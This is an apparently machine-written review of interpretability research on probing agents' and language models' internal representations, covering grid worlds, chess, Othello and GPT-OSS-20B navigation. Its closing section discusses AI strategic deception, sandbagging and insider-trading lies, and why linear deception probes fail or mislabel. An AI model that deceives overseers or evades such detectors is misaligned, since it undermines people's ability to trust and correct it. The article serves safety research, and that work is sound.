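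Cao built a 9 by 7 grid with three corridors, each leading to a goal. Two agents start at the bottom, each with a private goal, and lose points if they collide at the entrance to a corridor. Agent A can infer agent B's goal only from B's movements. Cao trained linear probes on A's cell state to predict B's corridor. Macro F1 was 0.344 at step zero, about chance for three corridors, and rose to 0.903 by step five.

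This result suggests that A works out what its partner B wants, but the probe could instead be predicting B's goal from B's position. After five steps B may be visibly heading for one corridor, and Cao reports no baseline trained on A's observations alone.

Cao then scaled the probe's weight vector for a corridor to match the size of A's cell state and added it to that state. A's action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but its route didn't change. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, 1.35 times as large.

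Cao next probed agents that others had trained to play Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup together. Their network compresses a 5 by 5 board into 64 numbers before the information reaches its memory, so there was no square-by-square layout to probe. Adding the probe's direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points. Cao couldn't tell why, because the direction didn't specify where the dish was or who was holding it.

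Cao also warns that the two corridor agents shared one set of weights, which confounds any claim that one agent models the other. The probe scored at chance at step zero, which suggests that B's goal doesn't leak to A directly. But A's network has itself learned to move towards each goal, and it may use the same features to process B's movements. A probe could then succeed even if A has no separate representation of B.

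*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) avoided this problem by training the partners separately. The Overcooked agent's memory was also a list of 128 numbers with no spatial layout. The agent's partners varied in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and it could choose which job its partner did. At the start of an episode, linear probes on the memory predicted the partner's speed at each job no better than chance, but their predictions improved as the episode went on. So a memory without a spatial layout can still be probed for some facts about a partner. However, the researchers didn't intervene on the probed directions.

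### Why reading and control come apart

Cao gives a geometric explanation for the failed intervention, which a network with two activations can illustrate. Suppose $h_1$ is 1 when the partner is walking right and −1 when the partner is walking left. The second activation, $h_2$, is a noisier version of the same signal, and the network's choice of whether to wait depends only on $h_2$, through the score $2h_2$. A probe for the partner's direction will rely mostly on $h_1$ because it is more accurate, so suppose the probe's weights are $w = (1, 0)$.

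If the partner is walking left and the activations are (−1, −0.8), the probe correctly predicts "left", and the score for waiting is −1.6. Adding $3w$ changes the activations to (2, −0.8). The probe now predicts "right", but the score for waiting is still −1.6. In general, if $v$ is the list of weights that produces an action's score, adding $\alpha w$ changes that score by

$$\alpha\, v \cdot w = \alpha\, \|v\|\, \|w\| \cos\theta$$

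where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. Fitting a probe makes $w$ good at prediction, but nothing in the procedure makes $\theta$ small. Cao's agent had 2,016 numbers in each layer's cell state, and two random directions in a space that large are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of around 0.02.

Cao didn't measure this angle, and there are other plausible explanations. The network updates its memory at every step, so A's next observation of B could have overwritten the injected belief. Bush and colleagues avoided this in Sokoban by repeating their edits. A also had its own goal to reach. Even a real change in its belief about B might have given it a reason to wait but little reason to switch corridors, so the experiment may have tested for the wrong behavior.

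A probe can also read information that the network uses but that doesn't determine its final output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles that Leela seems to solve in an intermediate layer but then gets wrong. They identified these puzzles by applying Leela's final output stage to the activations of earlier layers, which shows the move the network would choose at each layer. In these "forgotten" puzzles, probes predicted the third move of the correct line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. Interventions showed that this look-ahead still raised the probability of the correct first move. But the last layers favoured safer moves, and Leela usually played a quiet move instead of the winning sacrifice.

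The researchers reversed many of these errors by pushing the activations at layer 13 in a direction that made the network respond less to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They had chosen this direction by calculating how changes to the activations would affect the network's output, so it was likely to have some effect on behavior. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change corrected Leela's answers to 519 but made it fail 129 that it had solved before.

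Researchers can't change some concepts without changing others. In an example from McGrath and colleagues, a queen shields its king from attack, so moving the queen would also expose the king to check. Researchers could edit the network's activations directly, but that may put it in a state that no real position produces, and its behavior may then reveal little about normal play.

### The cost of choosing concepts by hand

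For each of these games, researchers had to choose which concepts to probe for. Stockfish's formulas apply only to chess, and Atari's memory addresses differ from game to game. In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) criticised earlier probes for needing careful handcrafting in each environment. They proposed two concepts that apply to almost any game: whether the agent receives a reward in the current state, and which action an expert would take.

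They used these probes to compare ways of training a network on game footage before it learns to play. Probing took ten minutes per run, while training an agent on the network took 8 to 12 hours and needed many repeats. Across nine Atari games, networks with better reward probes also tended to produce better players. The rank correlation was weaker for expert-action probes, at 0.57 and 0.39 on two measures of performance. These probes solve the labelling problem only by testing for something easier to predict. They help researchers choose between networks, but they don't show what an agent believes about its partner or where it plans to go.

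A program can also find the concepts. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero without defining them in advance, then asked four leading grandmasters to study positions that illustrated them. Experts still have to work out what each concept means.

AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans. Without internet access, the teams rediscovered on average 75.8% of the 11 main findings of Bush and colleagues, and did better on probing than on interventions. Simpler AI research systems rediscovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, partly because they chose unsuitable concepts to probe early on and never recovered. The models may have seen the original paper in training, but the simpler systems used the same models, so memory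 alone can't explain the teams' success. Choosing good concepts is still hard, but it may soon take much less human labour.

### Size, layout and task

Small size explains little of the success of probing in Sokoban. Probes also predict future moves well in Leela, which is far larger, and some small networks are harder to probe. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) used linear probes to identify the current subgoal in a transformer trained on a simple grid world. Their accuracy rose from 30% to only about 50% in the middle of the network, and near the output it fell again later in training.

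The task matters more, and some comparisons vary it while keeping the type of network the same. Linear probes on IRIS scored at most 0.85 for the ball in Breakout and 0.97 in Pong, which has a simpler screen. In DIAMOND, a linear probe on the same layer scored −0.27 in Breakout and 0.95 in Pong. Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained a version of their Overcooked agent that couldn't choose its partner's job. This version could do less with information about its partner, and linear probes recovered much less of that information, even though the agent had the same kind of memory and had trained with the same range of partners.

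A well-specified task also supplies the labels, without which researchers would have had trouble even checking whether their probes were right.

Spatial layout has a narrower role. The Overcooked results show that probes can read a fact about a whole situation without it, and *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) shows the same for some facts about location. Its agent searches for food in a 96 by 96 world and has a general-purpose memory with no built-in map, yet a decoder could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead. This was probably easier because the researchers had trained the agent to keep track of its current position.

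A memory's layout helps most when researchers want to edit a single square, as in Sokoban and chess. If the memory has no layout, they first have to find the relevant direction, and Cao's dish experiment shows that they may learn little from intervening on it.

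## A language model given a grid-world task

A language model has no memory laid out like a board, but researchers can describe a board to it in text and ask it for moves. Arghal, Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the closest match so far to the Sokoban experiments. GPT-OSS-20B is an open model from OpenAI and has about 20 billion parameters, roughly 15,000 times as many as FAR.AI's Sokoban agent.

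The task is to walk to a goal in as few steps as possible. The prompt shows a grid of between 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 squares, with one token marking each square as wall, open, goal or agent. The model writes brief reasoning and gives one move (up, down, left or right), then receives the updated grid. The researchers varied the density of obstacles from none to a full maze, and made ten grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and density.

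The researchers first hid most of the grid until the agent came near it. The model kept retracing its steps and walking towards dead ends it had already seen, and so did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model. The researchers therefore showed the whole grid, which also meant the model never had to remember anything about it.

The model played fairly well, with 97.3% of its moves optimal in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference, but adding a key to a grid with no door did. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards it. The researchers used probes to investigate how the model represents the grid and whether its mistakes come from representing it incorrectly.

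### Reading a map from three tokens

The probes read the residual stream at three tokens just after the prompt's content: a marker that ends the message, a marker that opens the next one, and the word "assistant". These tokens are the same in every prompt, so any information about the grid in their activations must have come from earlier tokens through attention. Each activation vector has 2,880 entries, and the researchers tried layers 7, 15 and 23. They combined these activations with the x and y coordinates of one square, and the probe classified that square as agent, goal, wall, open or padding. Padding extends smaller grids to 15 by 15 so that one probe can handle every size. To decode a whole map, the researchers ran the probe once per square, changing only the coordinates.

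They compared a linear probe with an MLP probe that has 1,024 hidden units. With all three vectors joined end to end, the linear probe has about 43,000 weights and the MLP probe about 9 million. Layer 15 gave the best maps, and the conference poster by Arghal and colleagues breaks down its results by grid size:

| Grid size | MLP accuracy | Linear accuracy | Agent recall / precision | Goal recall / precision | Wall recall / precision |
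|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 72.4% | 20.3% | 100% / 20% | 99% / 30% | 83% / 83% |
| 9 | 69.4% | 28.7% | 99% / 13% | 93% / 18% | 71% / 85% |
| 11 | 74.7% | 31.6% | 85% / 21% | 83% / 15% | 68% / 87% |
| 13 | 70.7% | 27.6% | 71% / 18% | 94% / 9% | 69% / 78% |
| 15 | 69.0% | 39.1% | 72% / 12% | 87% / 7% | 67% / 74% |

The paper's text quotes the linear probe's best result, 39.1%. Accuracy is also hard to judge without a baseline. The per-class scores imply that roughly 60% of the squares in the 7 by 7 grids are walls, so always predicting "wall" would score about 60%. The MLP probe scores about 12 points above that, and the linear probe about 40 points below it.

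The agent and goal columns show high recall and very low precision. In an 11 by 11 grid, the MLP probe finds the agent 85% of the time, but only 21% of the squares it labels "agent" are correct, so it must label about four squares (0.85 ÷ 0.21). In a 15 by 15 grid, it labels about 12 squares as the goal. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a coarse map, with only approximate positions for the agent and the goal.

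Some of the blur comes from how they trained the probe. Each grid has only one goal, so they repeated the examples of rare classes until every class was equally common. Suppose the probe's input is ten times as likely when a square is the goal as when it is open. With equal numbers of each class, the probability that the square is the goal is 10/11, or 91%. In a real grid with 60 open squares and one goal, it is 10/70, or 14%. The probe would label this square "goal" and usually be wrong, even if it had learned its training data perfectly.

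A fairer measure is to take the single square with the highest probability. That square was correct for the agent and the goal in about 80% of the smallest grids, and in at most 40% of the largest. Even in 15 by 15 grids, though, it was less than two steps from the right square on average, compared with about ten steps between two random squares. So these three tokens carry the rough positions of the agent and the goal.

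The evidence about walls is less clear than the paper suggests. Arghal and colleagues conclude from the lower recall for walls that the model doesn't represent them in detail. But a recall of 67% to 83% isn't poor, precision is far higher for walls than for the agent or goal, and in the smallest grids recall was worse for open squares (52%). However, if every grid has walls around its edge, as the example in the prompt does, a probe could identify those squares from their coordinates alone. The researchers report no probe trained only on coordinates, so we can't tell how much of the wall score came from the activations.

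The model can also get details missing from the blurred map at these tokens by attending to the full grid, which is still in the prompt with one token per square. The Sokoban probes read the memory that the agent carries forward, whereas these probes read three formatting tokens where the model may not have needed to store a map. Replacing the activations at those tokens in a single layer never changed the model's move.

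### Why the linear probe had to fail

Arghal and colleagues' linear probe could not have read a map from any activations, so the MLP probe's much better performance does not establish their conclusion that the model encodes the grid non-linearly.

For class $k$ and the square at $(x, y)$, the linear probe computes

$$\ell_k(x, y) = w_k \cdot h + a_k x + b_k y + c_k$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations, and $w_k$, $a_k$, $b_k$ and $c_k$ are fixed after training. Within one grid, $h$ is the same for every square, so $w_k \cdot h$ adds the same amount everywhere. Only the coordinates differ between squares, and their weights don't depend on the activations.

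To label the goal correctly, the probe must score "goal" above "open" at the goal's square and below it at every open square. The difference between the two scores has the same form as the scores themselves:

$$D(x, y) = u \cdot h + \alpha x + \beta y + \gamma$$

Suppose the goal is at (3, 4), with open squares to its left and right. Since $D$ changes by the same amount, $\alpha$, with each step to the right,

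$$D(3,4) = \frac{D(2,4) + D(4,4)}{2}$$

If the probe labels both neighbours correctly, $D$ is negative at (2, 4) and (4, 4), so it is also negative at (3, 4). The probe then scores "open" above "goal" at the goal itself and mislabels it. The same argument applies to an agent in an open row and to a single open square between two walls.

Moving the goal causes a second problem. The difference $D(3,4) - D(8,2)$ equals $-5\alpha + 2\beta$, which doesn't contain $h$, so the same one of these two squares looks more like a goal in every grid. If the goal is at (3, 4) in one grid and at (8, 2) in another, and the other square is open each time, no linear probe of this kind can label both squares correctly in both grids.

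The linear probe would fail even if two entries in the activations were exactly the goal's coordinates, $g_x$ and $g_y$. To tell whether a square at $(x, y)$ is the goal, a probe has to compare $x$ with $g_x$, for example through $-(x - g_x)^2$, which includes the product $2xg_x$. An MLP probe can approximate that product, but a linear probe can't because it only computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The gap between the two probes therefore shows that matching a coordinate to an activation is a non-linear operation, which is true regardless of the model or what it represents.

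A fairer test would fit a separate linear probe for each square:

$$\ell_{k,x,y} = w_{k,x,y} \cdot h + b_{k,x,y}$$

Now the weights on the activations can differ between squares, so the probe for (3, 4) can learn a direction that represents "the goal is at (3, 4)". For a 15 by 15 grid with five classes, this probe has about 9.7 million weights, slightly more than the MLP probe, but each score is still linear in the activations.

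The appendices contain no such control. They do compare a single probe for all sizes with MLP probes trained for each size, and the size-specific probes did better on small grids and about equally well on large ones. They also report a test that bears indirectly on the argument, in which the researchers trained probes to predict the number of steps to the goal. This is a single number for the whole grid, so the probes need no coordinates. The linear probe did about as well as the MLP probe on this test, and the large gap between them appears only in the task where a linear probe can't succeed. Before the model reasoned, the average error was 3.40 steps for the linear probe and 3.16 for the MLP, and $R^2$ was slightly higher for the linear one (0.42 against 0.40).

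Arghal and colleagues have published their code, activations and trained probes, so other researchers could run the missing control without collecting new data.

### How researchers read Othello boards

The same dispute arose earlier over a transformer trained on the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on millions of lists of legal moves, such as "A4", without showing it a board. They then trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Arghal and colleagues cite this work as a loose inspiration for their probe, but Li and colleagues' probes didn't take coordinates as input, so linear ones could in principle have worked.

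The linear probes still did badly. Their error never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on a network with random weights. MLP probes reached 1.7% error, compared with about 26% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned this conclusion by changing the labels. Because the model has to predict legal moves for both players in turn, the researchers labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This raised the accuracy of linear probes on the same model from about 75% to 99.6%. When the researchers used the probes' directions to edit the model's representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to match the edited board about as well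 as they had with Li and colleagues' more complicated method.

The algebra explains the size of the jump. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc is black when $m$ and $t$ have the same sign, so that $mt = 1$. No linear probe can detect that two numbers have the same sign, as the earlier example with two activations showed. The model represented $m$ linearly, but the first set of labels corresponded to $mt$.

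So even separate probes for each square can wrongly suggest that a representation is non-linear if their labels don't match the model's own variables. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a transformer that solved 97.5% of test Sudoku puzzles. Their 81 linear probes for the digit in each square reached only about 80% accuracy. But linear probes for which digits could still go in each empty square were perfectly accurate in the middle layers, as were probes for whether a row, column or box already contained a given digit. The first probes were labelled with the contents of each square, but the network represents the puzzle in terms of its rules.

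The same could happen with the grid task. If GPT-OSS-20B stores the goal's column as a single number, a linear probe could estimate it, but a separate linear classifier for column 3 would struggle because "equal to 3" is not a linear function of the number. Separate probes for each square would be a better test than the one Arghal and colleagues ran, but a failure would still be hard to interpret.

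A successful probe is easier to interpret than a failed one, and *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a success on the same model. GPT-OSS-20B navigated 5 by 5 grids in which it could see only the four neighbouring squares. The prompt listed the squares seen so far by their coordinates. A linear probe with separate weights for each square used the model's activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether that square was free, blocked or not yet seen. It was right for 96.28% of squares and got all 25 right in 72.18% of maps. Always guessing the most common label for each position got about 61% of squares right and no complete maps.

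Their probes did not label the agent or the goal, but another set of linear probes on the same token predicted the shortest distance to the goal from every square. At squares where known obstacles forced a detour, these predictions were much more accurate than counting the steps in a straight route, so the probes must have been using information about both the goal's position and the obstacles around it.

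This makes the non-linear interpretation of the earlier experiment unlikely but doesn't rule it out for larger grids. A 15 by 15 grid has nine times as many squares. The two prompts also differ, and a list of coordinates may be easier for a language model to work with than a drawing made of symbols. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) used a similar design on networks trained only on mazes, with separate linear probes for each position, and reconstructed the maze from one token's activations.

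### How much the larger probe might compute itself

Although the linear probe may have been too weak, the MLP probe may have been strong enough to have computed part of the map itself. Nanda raises the same concern about the Othello probes in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, though Li and colleagues at least used a random network for comparison. Arghal and colleagues report no comparable baseline for their maps.

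*Grid or Nodes?* (2026) shows how much the choice of probe can matter. It tests a world model that has a grid-shaped memory and must track coloured blocks after they move out of view. A linear probe with 1,282 weights, applied to one memory position at a time, found 66% of the hidden blocks. A convolutional probe with 7.06 million weights, more than half as many as the world model itself, found 89%. For blocks in view, the two probes' results agreed. The larger probe found the extra hidden blocks by combining neighbouring positions, non-linear processing, or both.

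For GPT-OSS-20B, the MLP probe must do some computation to match the coordinates to the activations. This is harmless because it only looks up a position. But the probe might also do more, such as fill in walls based on the typical layout of the training grids, and its accuracy of about 70% isn't enough to tell whether it does.

### What changes after the model has reasoned

Arghal and colleagues also probed the same three kinds of token after the model had written its reasoning and just before it gave its move. On 11 by 11 grids, the decoded map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. Recall for the agent fell from 85% to 55%, for the goal from 83% to 56%, and for open squares from 81% to 51%. Recall for walls stayed at 68%.

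They suggest that reasoning reorganises the model's representations so that they hold less about the layout and more about the next move. This is plausible, because the layout matters less once the model has picked a move. But not all spatial information became harder to read. The MLP probe's average error for the distance to the goal fell from 3.16 steps to 2.67, although its $R^2$ also fell slightly. The linear probe improved on both measures.

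Some of the drop may come from the probe. According to the paper, the map experiments use probes trained on activations from before the reasoning unless otherwise stated, and no exception is given for this comparison. If the researchers applied the old probe to the later activations, it might have missed a map that was still there but encoded along different directions. Training a new probe on the later activations would show whether this happened.

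### Mistaken beliefs or a mistaken probe

An agent with a false picture of the grid may make a bad move that is sensible given what it believes. To look for such cases, Arghal and colleagues decoded a map at each step and compared the model's move with the best moves on that map. Averaged over the five grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. The figure ranged from 37.4% in full mazes to 88.4% in grids with few obstacles. The researchers conclude that inaccurate representations explain a substantial share of the model's failures.

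A small error by the probe can also make a mistake look sensible. Suppose the agent is at (5, 5) and the goal is directly above it at (5, 8), so moving right is a mistake. If the probe places the goal one square too far to the right, at (6, 8), then moving right becomes optimal on the decoded map, whatever the real cause of the mistake. In an open grid, two of the four moves are optimal whenever the goal is in a different row and column from the agent, so many mistakes would look optimal by chance even on an unrelated map. The researchers don't report how many would.

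The model's moves also fit the true grid better than the decoded map. Averaged over the grid sizes, 86.9% of moves were optimal on the true grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. Of the moves that were not optimal on the decoded map, 61.1% to 86.6% were optimal on the true grid, depending on grid size. If the decoded map accurately recorded what the model believed, the model's moves should fit it at least as well as they fit the true grid.

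Arghal and colleagues reply that choosing a single square for the agent and the goal discards information about the model's uncertainty. When they allowed the 3, 5 or 10 most probable positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But each extra position gives a move another chance to count as optimal. With ten possible goals around the true one, most moves will lead towards at least one of them. A fair comparison would give the true grid the same number of nearby positions.

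### Decoding the next ten moves

To decode plans, the researchers trained a small transformer to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations at the three tokens. The transformer predicts all ten moves at once, so it can't build a route from its own earlier guesses. They trained it on 3,000 routes and tested it on 300, counting a prediction as correct for length $N$ only if the first $N$ moves all matched. Random guessing among four moves would succeed with probability $0.25^N$.

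The best probe had two layers. It predicted the next move correctly 66.49% of the time from activations taken after the model's reasoning, compared with 41.5% from those taken before. For sequences of five or more moves, however, the activations from before the reasoning gave better predictions. With these, the probe predicted 7.3% of five-move sequences exactly, compared with 0.098% by chance, and 3.8% of seven-move sequences, compared with 0.006% by chance.

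These figures are far above chance, but chance is a very weak baseline here because routes aren't random. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent repeats its previous move 70% of the time. A decoder that always predicts five moves to the right would then be correct in $0.25 \times 0.7^4$ of cases, or about 6%, without reading anything from the model. A score of 7.3% might therefore reflect little more than a tendency to walk in straight lines. A baseline built from the typical shapes of routes would be much more informative than $0.25^N$.

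The next-move result has a different weakness. The paper notes that after reasoning, the model gives its chosen move a probability close to 1. The reasoning text has often settled the move by then, so a classifier given only this text might do as well as the probe. The probe also misses the move a third of the time, even though the decision is practically fixed and the model has that information available.

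Arghal and colleagues argue that the decoder isn't solving the grid itself, because if it were, a four-layer decoder should beat a two-layer one, and it didn't consistently do so. This result is somewhat reassuring, but the four-layer decoder might have failed to do better because it overfit the training set of only 3,000 routes.

Arghal and colleagues probed only for a list of moves in order. The Sokoban work suggests a better approach, since probing square by square worked far better there than probing for future actions in order. A probe could predict, for each square, whether the model will step onto it and from which direction. These labels would be just as easy to compute from the finished routes.

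### What the comparison with Sokoban can support

| | Sokoban agent (Bush and colleagues) | GPT-OSS-20B (Arghal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | What the agent later did at each square | Contents of each square in the prompt; the model's next ten moves |
| Place probed | The agent's memory at the queried square | Three formatting tokens, the same for every square |
| Probe size | 160 or 1,440 weights | About 43,000 (linear) or 9 million (MLP) for maps; a small transformer for plans |
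| Concept | Direction of the agent's or a box's next move at a square | What is on the square now; the next moves in order |
| Metric | Macro F1 | Accuracy, recall and precision for maps; exact match of the first N moves for plans |
| Baseline | The same probes on the raw board | None for maps; random guessing for plans |

The difference in metric is the easiest to fix. For 11 by 11 grids before reasoning, the MLP probe's precision and recall give F1 scores of about 0.76 for walls, 0.77 for open squares, 0.34 for the agent and 0.25 for the goal. Their average, the macro F1, is 0.53, well below the accuracy of 75%. After reasoning, the macro F1 is about 0.37. The Sokoban probes on activations scored between 0.80 and 0.95.

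That gap should not be attributed to the language model's size, because the experiments differed in several other ways. The Sokoban probes predicted future events, while the map probes read information already in the prompt. That difference alone should have made the language model easier to probe. But the choice of where to probe strongly favoured the small agent, whose memory has a position for every square, while the three tokens have no such positions. The Sokoban agent was also trained on only one game, whereas the language model received these grids only through a prompt. Repeating the rare classes during training also lowered the language model's F1 scores for the agent and the goal.

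The differences in the place and concept probed are the clearest reasons this comparison can't show the effect of scale, since either could produce a gap this large between two networks of the same size. A better test would change only the model and keep the task, concept, place and probe the same. Luo and colleagues come closest to this with two models from one family. Their linear probes recovered the complete 5 by 5 map in 79.73% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 79.02% for Qwen2.5-32B, so the map was almost as easy to recover from a model more than four times as large.

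## What counts as a correct label for a belief, goal or lie

Luo and colleagues could label every square of their maps because the prompt contained the answer, and Bush and colleagues could label every push because they had a record of the game. Safety researchers most want to read what a language model believes, what it wants and whether it means to deceive someone, but no such record exists for these properties. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a shortage of reliably labelled examples is the main bottleneck in research on detecting deception. If they are right, a small model with uncertain labels is harder to probe than a huge one with good labels.

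In strategic deception, an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. If a probe for deception flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts, we can't tell whether it works unless we know which transcripts are deceptive.

### Three ways to mislabel deception

Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go and play in the garden. The whining gives its owner a false belief, but the dog may simply have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who has obviously stopped believing it, a reflex is the more likely explanation. Smith and colleagues give the example of a language model that researchers fine-tuned to answer incorrectly whenever the user's name was Alice. The model is probably reacting to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything. A probe that detects this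 reflex might miss a deliberate plan to deceive, because the two may have little in common inside the network.

Role-play can also make it unclear whether an answer is a lie. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, which MASK counts as dishonest. But the answer also described the agent snapping to attention and holding the President's gaze, as a short story would, and an author who invents a lying character isn't lying to the reader. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to come from real use. The larger, newer models called most of them unconvincing, and Gemini often named an AI safety researcher as the likely author.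 This kind of test may therefore get less reliable as models improve.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it then introduced itself as Qwen. They think the prompt really did change Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its answer was an honest mistake and should not be labeled a lie. Gemini kept to the claim unless they gave it convincing evidence or used prompts close to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's training). The effect disappeared when the instructions told Gemini to pretend to be Qwen.

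### Inferring a belief from a goal and an action

Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts its behaviour. They add that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps to infer the third. If a man who wants to stay dry picks up an umbrella, he probably expects rain. If we don't know what he wants, we can infer much less, since he might be returning the umbrella to a friend.

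Researchers know a game-playing agent's reward and can see every action it takes. If a Sokoban agent keeps pushing a box towards a corridor researchers have just walled off, it probably hasn't registered the wall.

Researchers have much less evidence for labelling a chat model's beliefs. They disagree about which desires, if any, to attribute to it. "Reducing training loss" is too abstract to help, just as "maximising genetic fitness" doesn't describe what an animal thinks about. The model's actions are also mostly utterances. If someone says that a safe is empty and then stands guard over it, we can tell from the action that they lied, but if a chat model says one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another, nothing shows which statement it believed.

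This contrast has a limit, because an agent's goal can differ from its reward. Suppose every maze in training had its exit in the top right-hand corner. An agent that learned to look for exits and an agent that learned to head for that corner would earn the same reward. In a new maze with the exit elsewhere, the second agent would still head for the corner, which Shah and colleagues (2022) call goal misgeneralization. A researcher who assumed it was looking for the exit would misread its behaviour. The Sokoban labels avoid this problem because they record moves, but a probe for the agent's goal would not. Researchers could test a maze agent's goal by moving the exit and watching where the agent goes, but a comparable test is much harder to run for a chat model's supposed goals.

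In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs. They also find that more capable models' outputs are generally easier to predict from their inferred beliefs. Belief may therefore be a better-defined thing to label in newer models than in older ones.

### Starting from simple lies

Smith and colleagues assess five ways around the labelling problems and expect none to be sufficient alone. One is to train a probe on simple lies and hope that it generalises to serious ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), and Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe and build on their method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). The model is told to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then processes a factual sentence.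 The probe learns to predict which instruction the model received. It doesn't see the last five tokens of the sentence, so it can't just detect whether the statement turns out to be true. The labels are certainly correct, but they record only which role the model was told to play.

According to Natarajan and colleagues, AUROC was above 0.96 on test sets that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later found that the probe scored each reply by its average over tokens, but the released code set the alarm threshold using the scores of individual tokens. With a corrected threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive replies in the role-playing test set instead of 96%.

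Others found that the probes did not generalise well. Parrack and colleagues (2025) reported that the probes often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and lying replies, and found that the probes performed near chance in many of its settings.

Natarajan and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of replies from Gemma 2 9B. The standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. On MASK questions about known facts, the AUROC was 0.374, so honest replies usually scored as more deceptive than lies.

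They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, layers, training facts and token choices. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance and the layer only 2.7%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%. So the definition of deception used for the labels mattered far more than the layer, although the researchers compared only three layers of Gemma.

The best single pair of instructions raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Picking the best pair for each test set raised it to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers picked the pairs after seeing the results. Probes trained on 80% of a test set scored at least 0.993 on the remaining 20% for nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the two classes within a set, but some of that information may reflect how the researchers built the set rather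 than deception.

Model size does not explain these failures. Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered trivia questions under instructions to lie or be honest. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

### Labelling falsehoods instead of deceit

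Another workaround is to ignore intent and label only whether a model says something it believes to be false. Smith and colleagues see advantages in this because such statements are easier to elicit than strategic deception. But Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, shows that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, which this method would label as honest.

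Researchers also need to know what the model believes. Early truth probes relied on well-known facts, which a model presumably believes if it has learned them. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reconstructed one such method on LLaMA 30b, using small MLP probes. After training on statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, a probe on the last layer classified 82.6% of scientific facts correctly. On negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it scored 40.8%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 52.6% and 60.1%, depending on the layer.

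Levinstein and Herrmann also tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues designed in 2022 to work without labels. CCS takes a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$ and trains a probe $p$ to make this penalty small:

$$\left(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\right)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second when one of them is close to 0. A probe that tracks truth can make both terms small, but so can a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it, since $(1-1-0)^2 + 0^2 = 0$. CCS includes a normalisation step meant to prevent this, but it failed on LLaMA 30b. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for plain sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55.2%.

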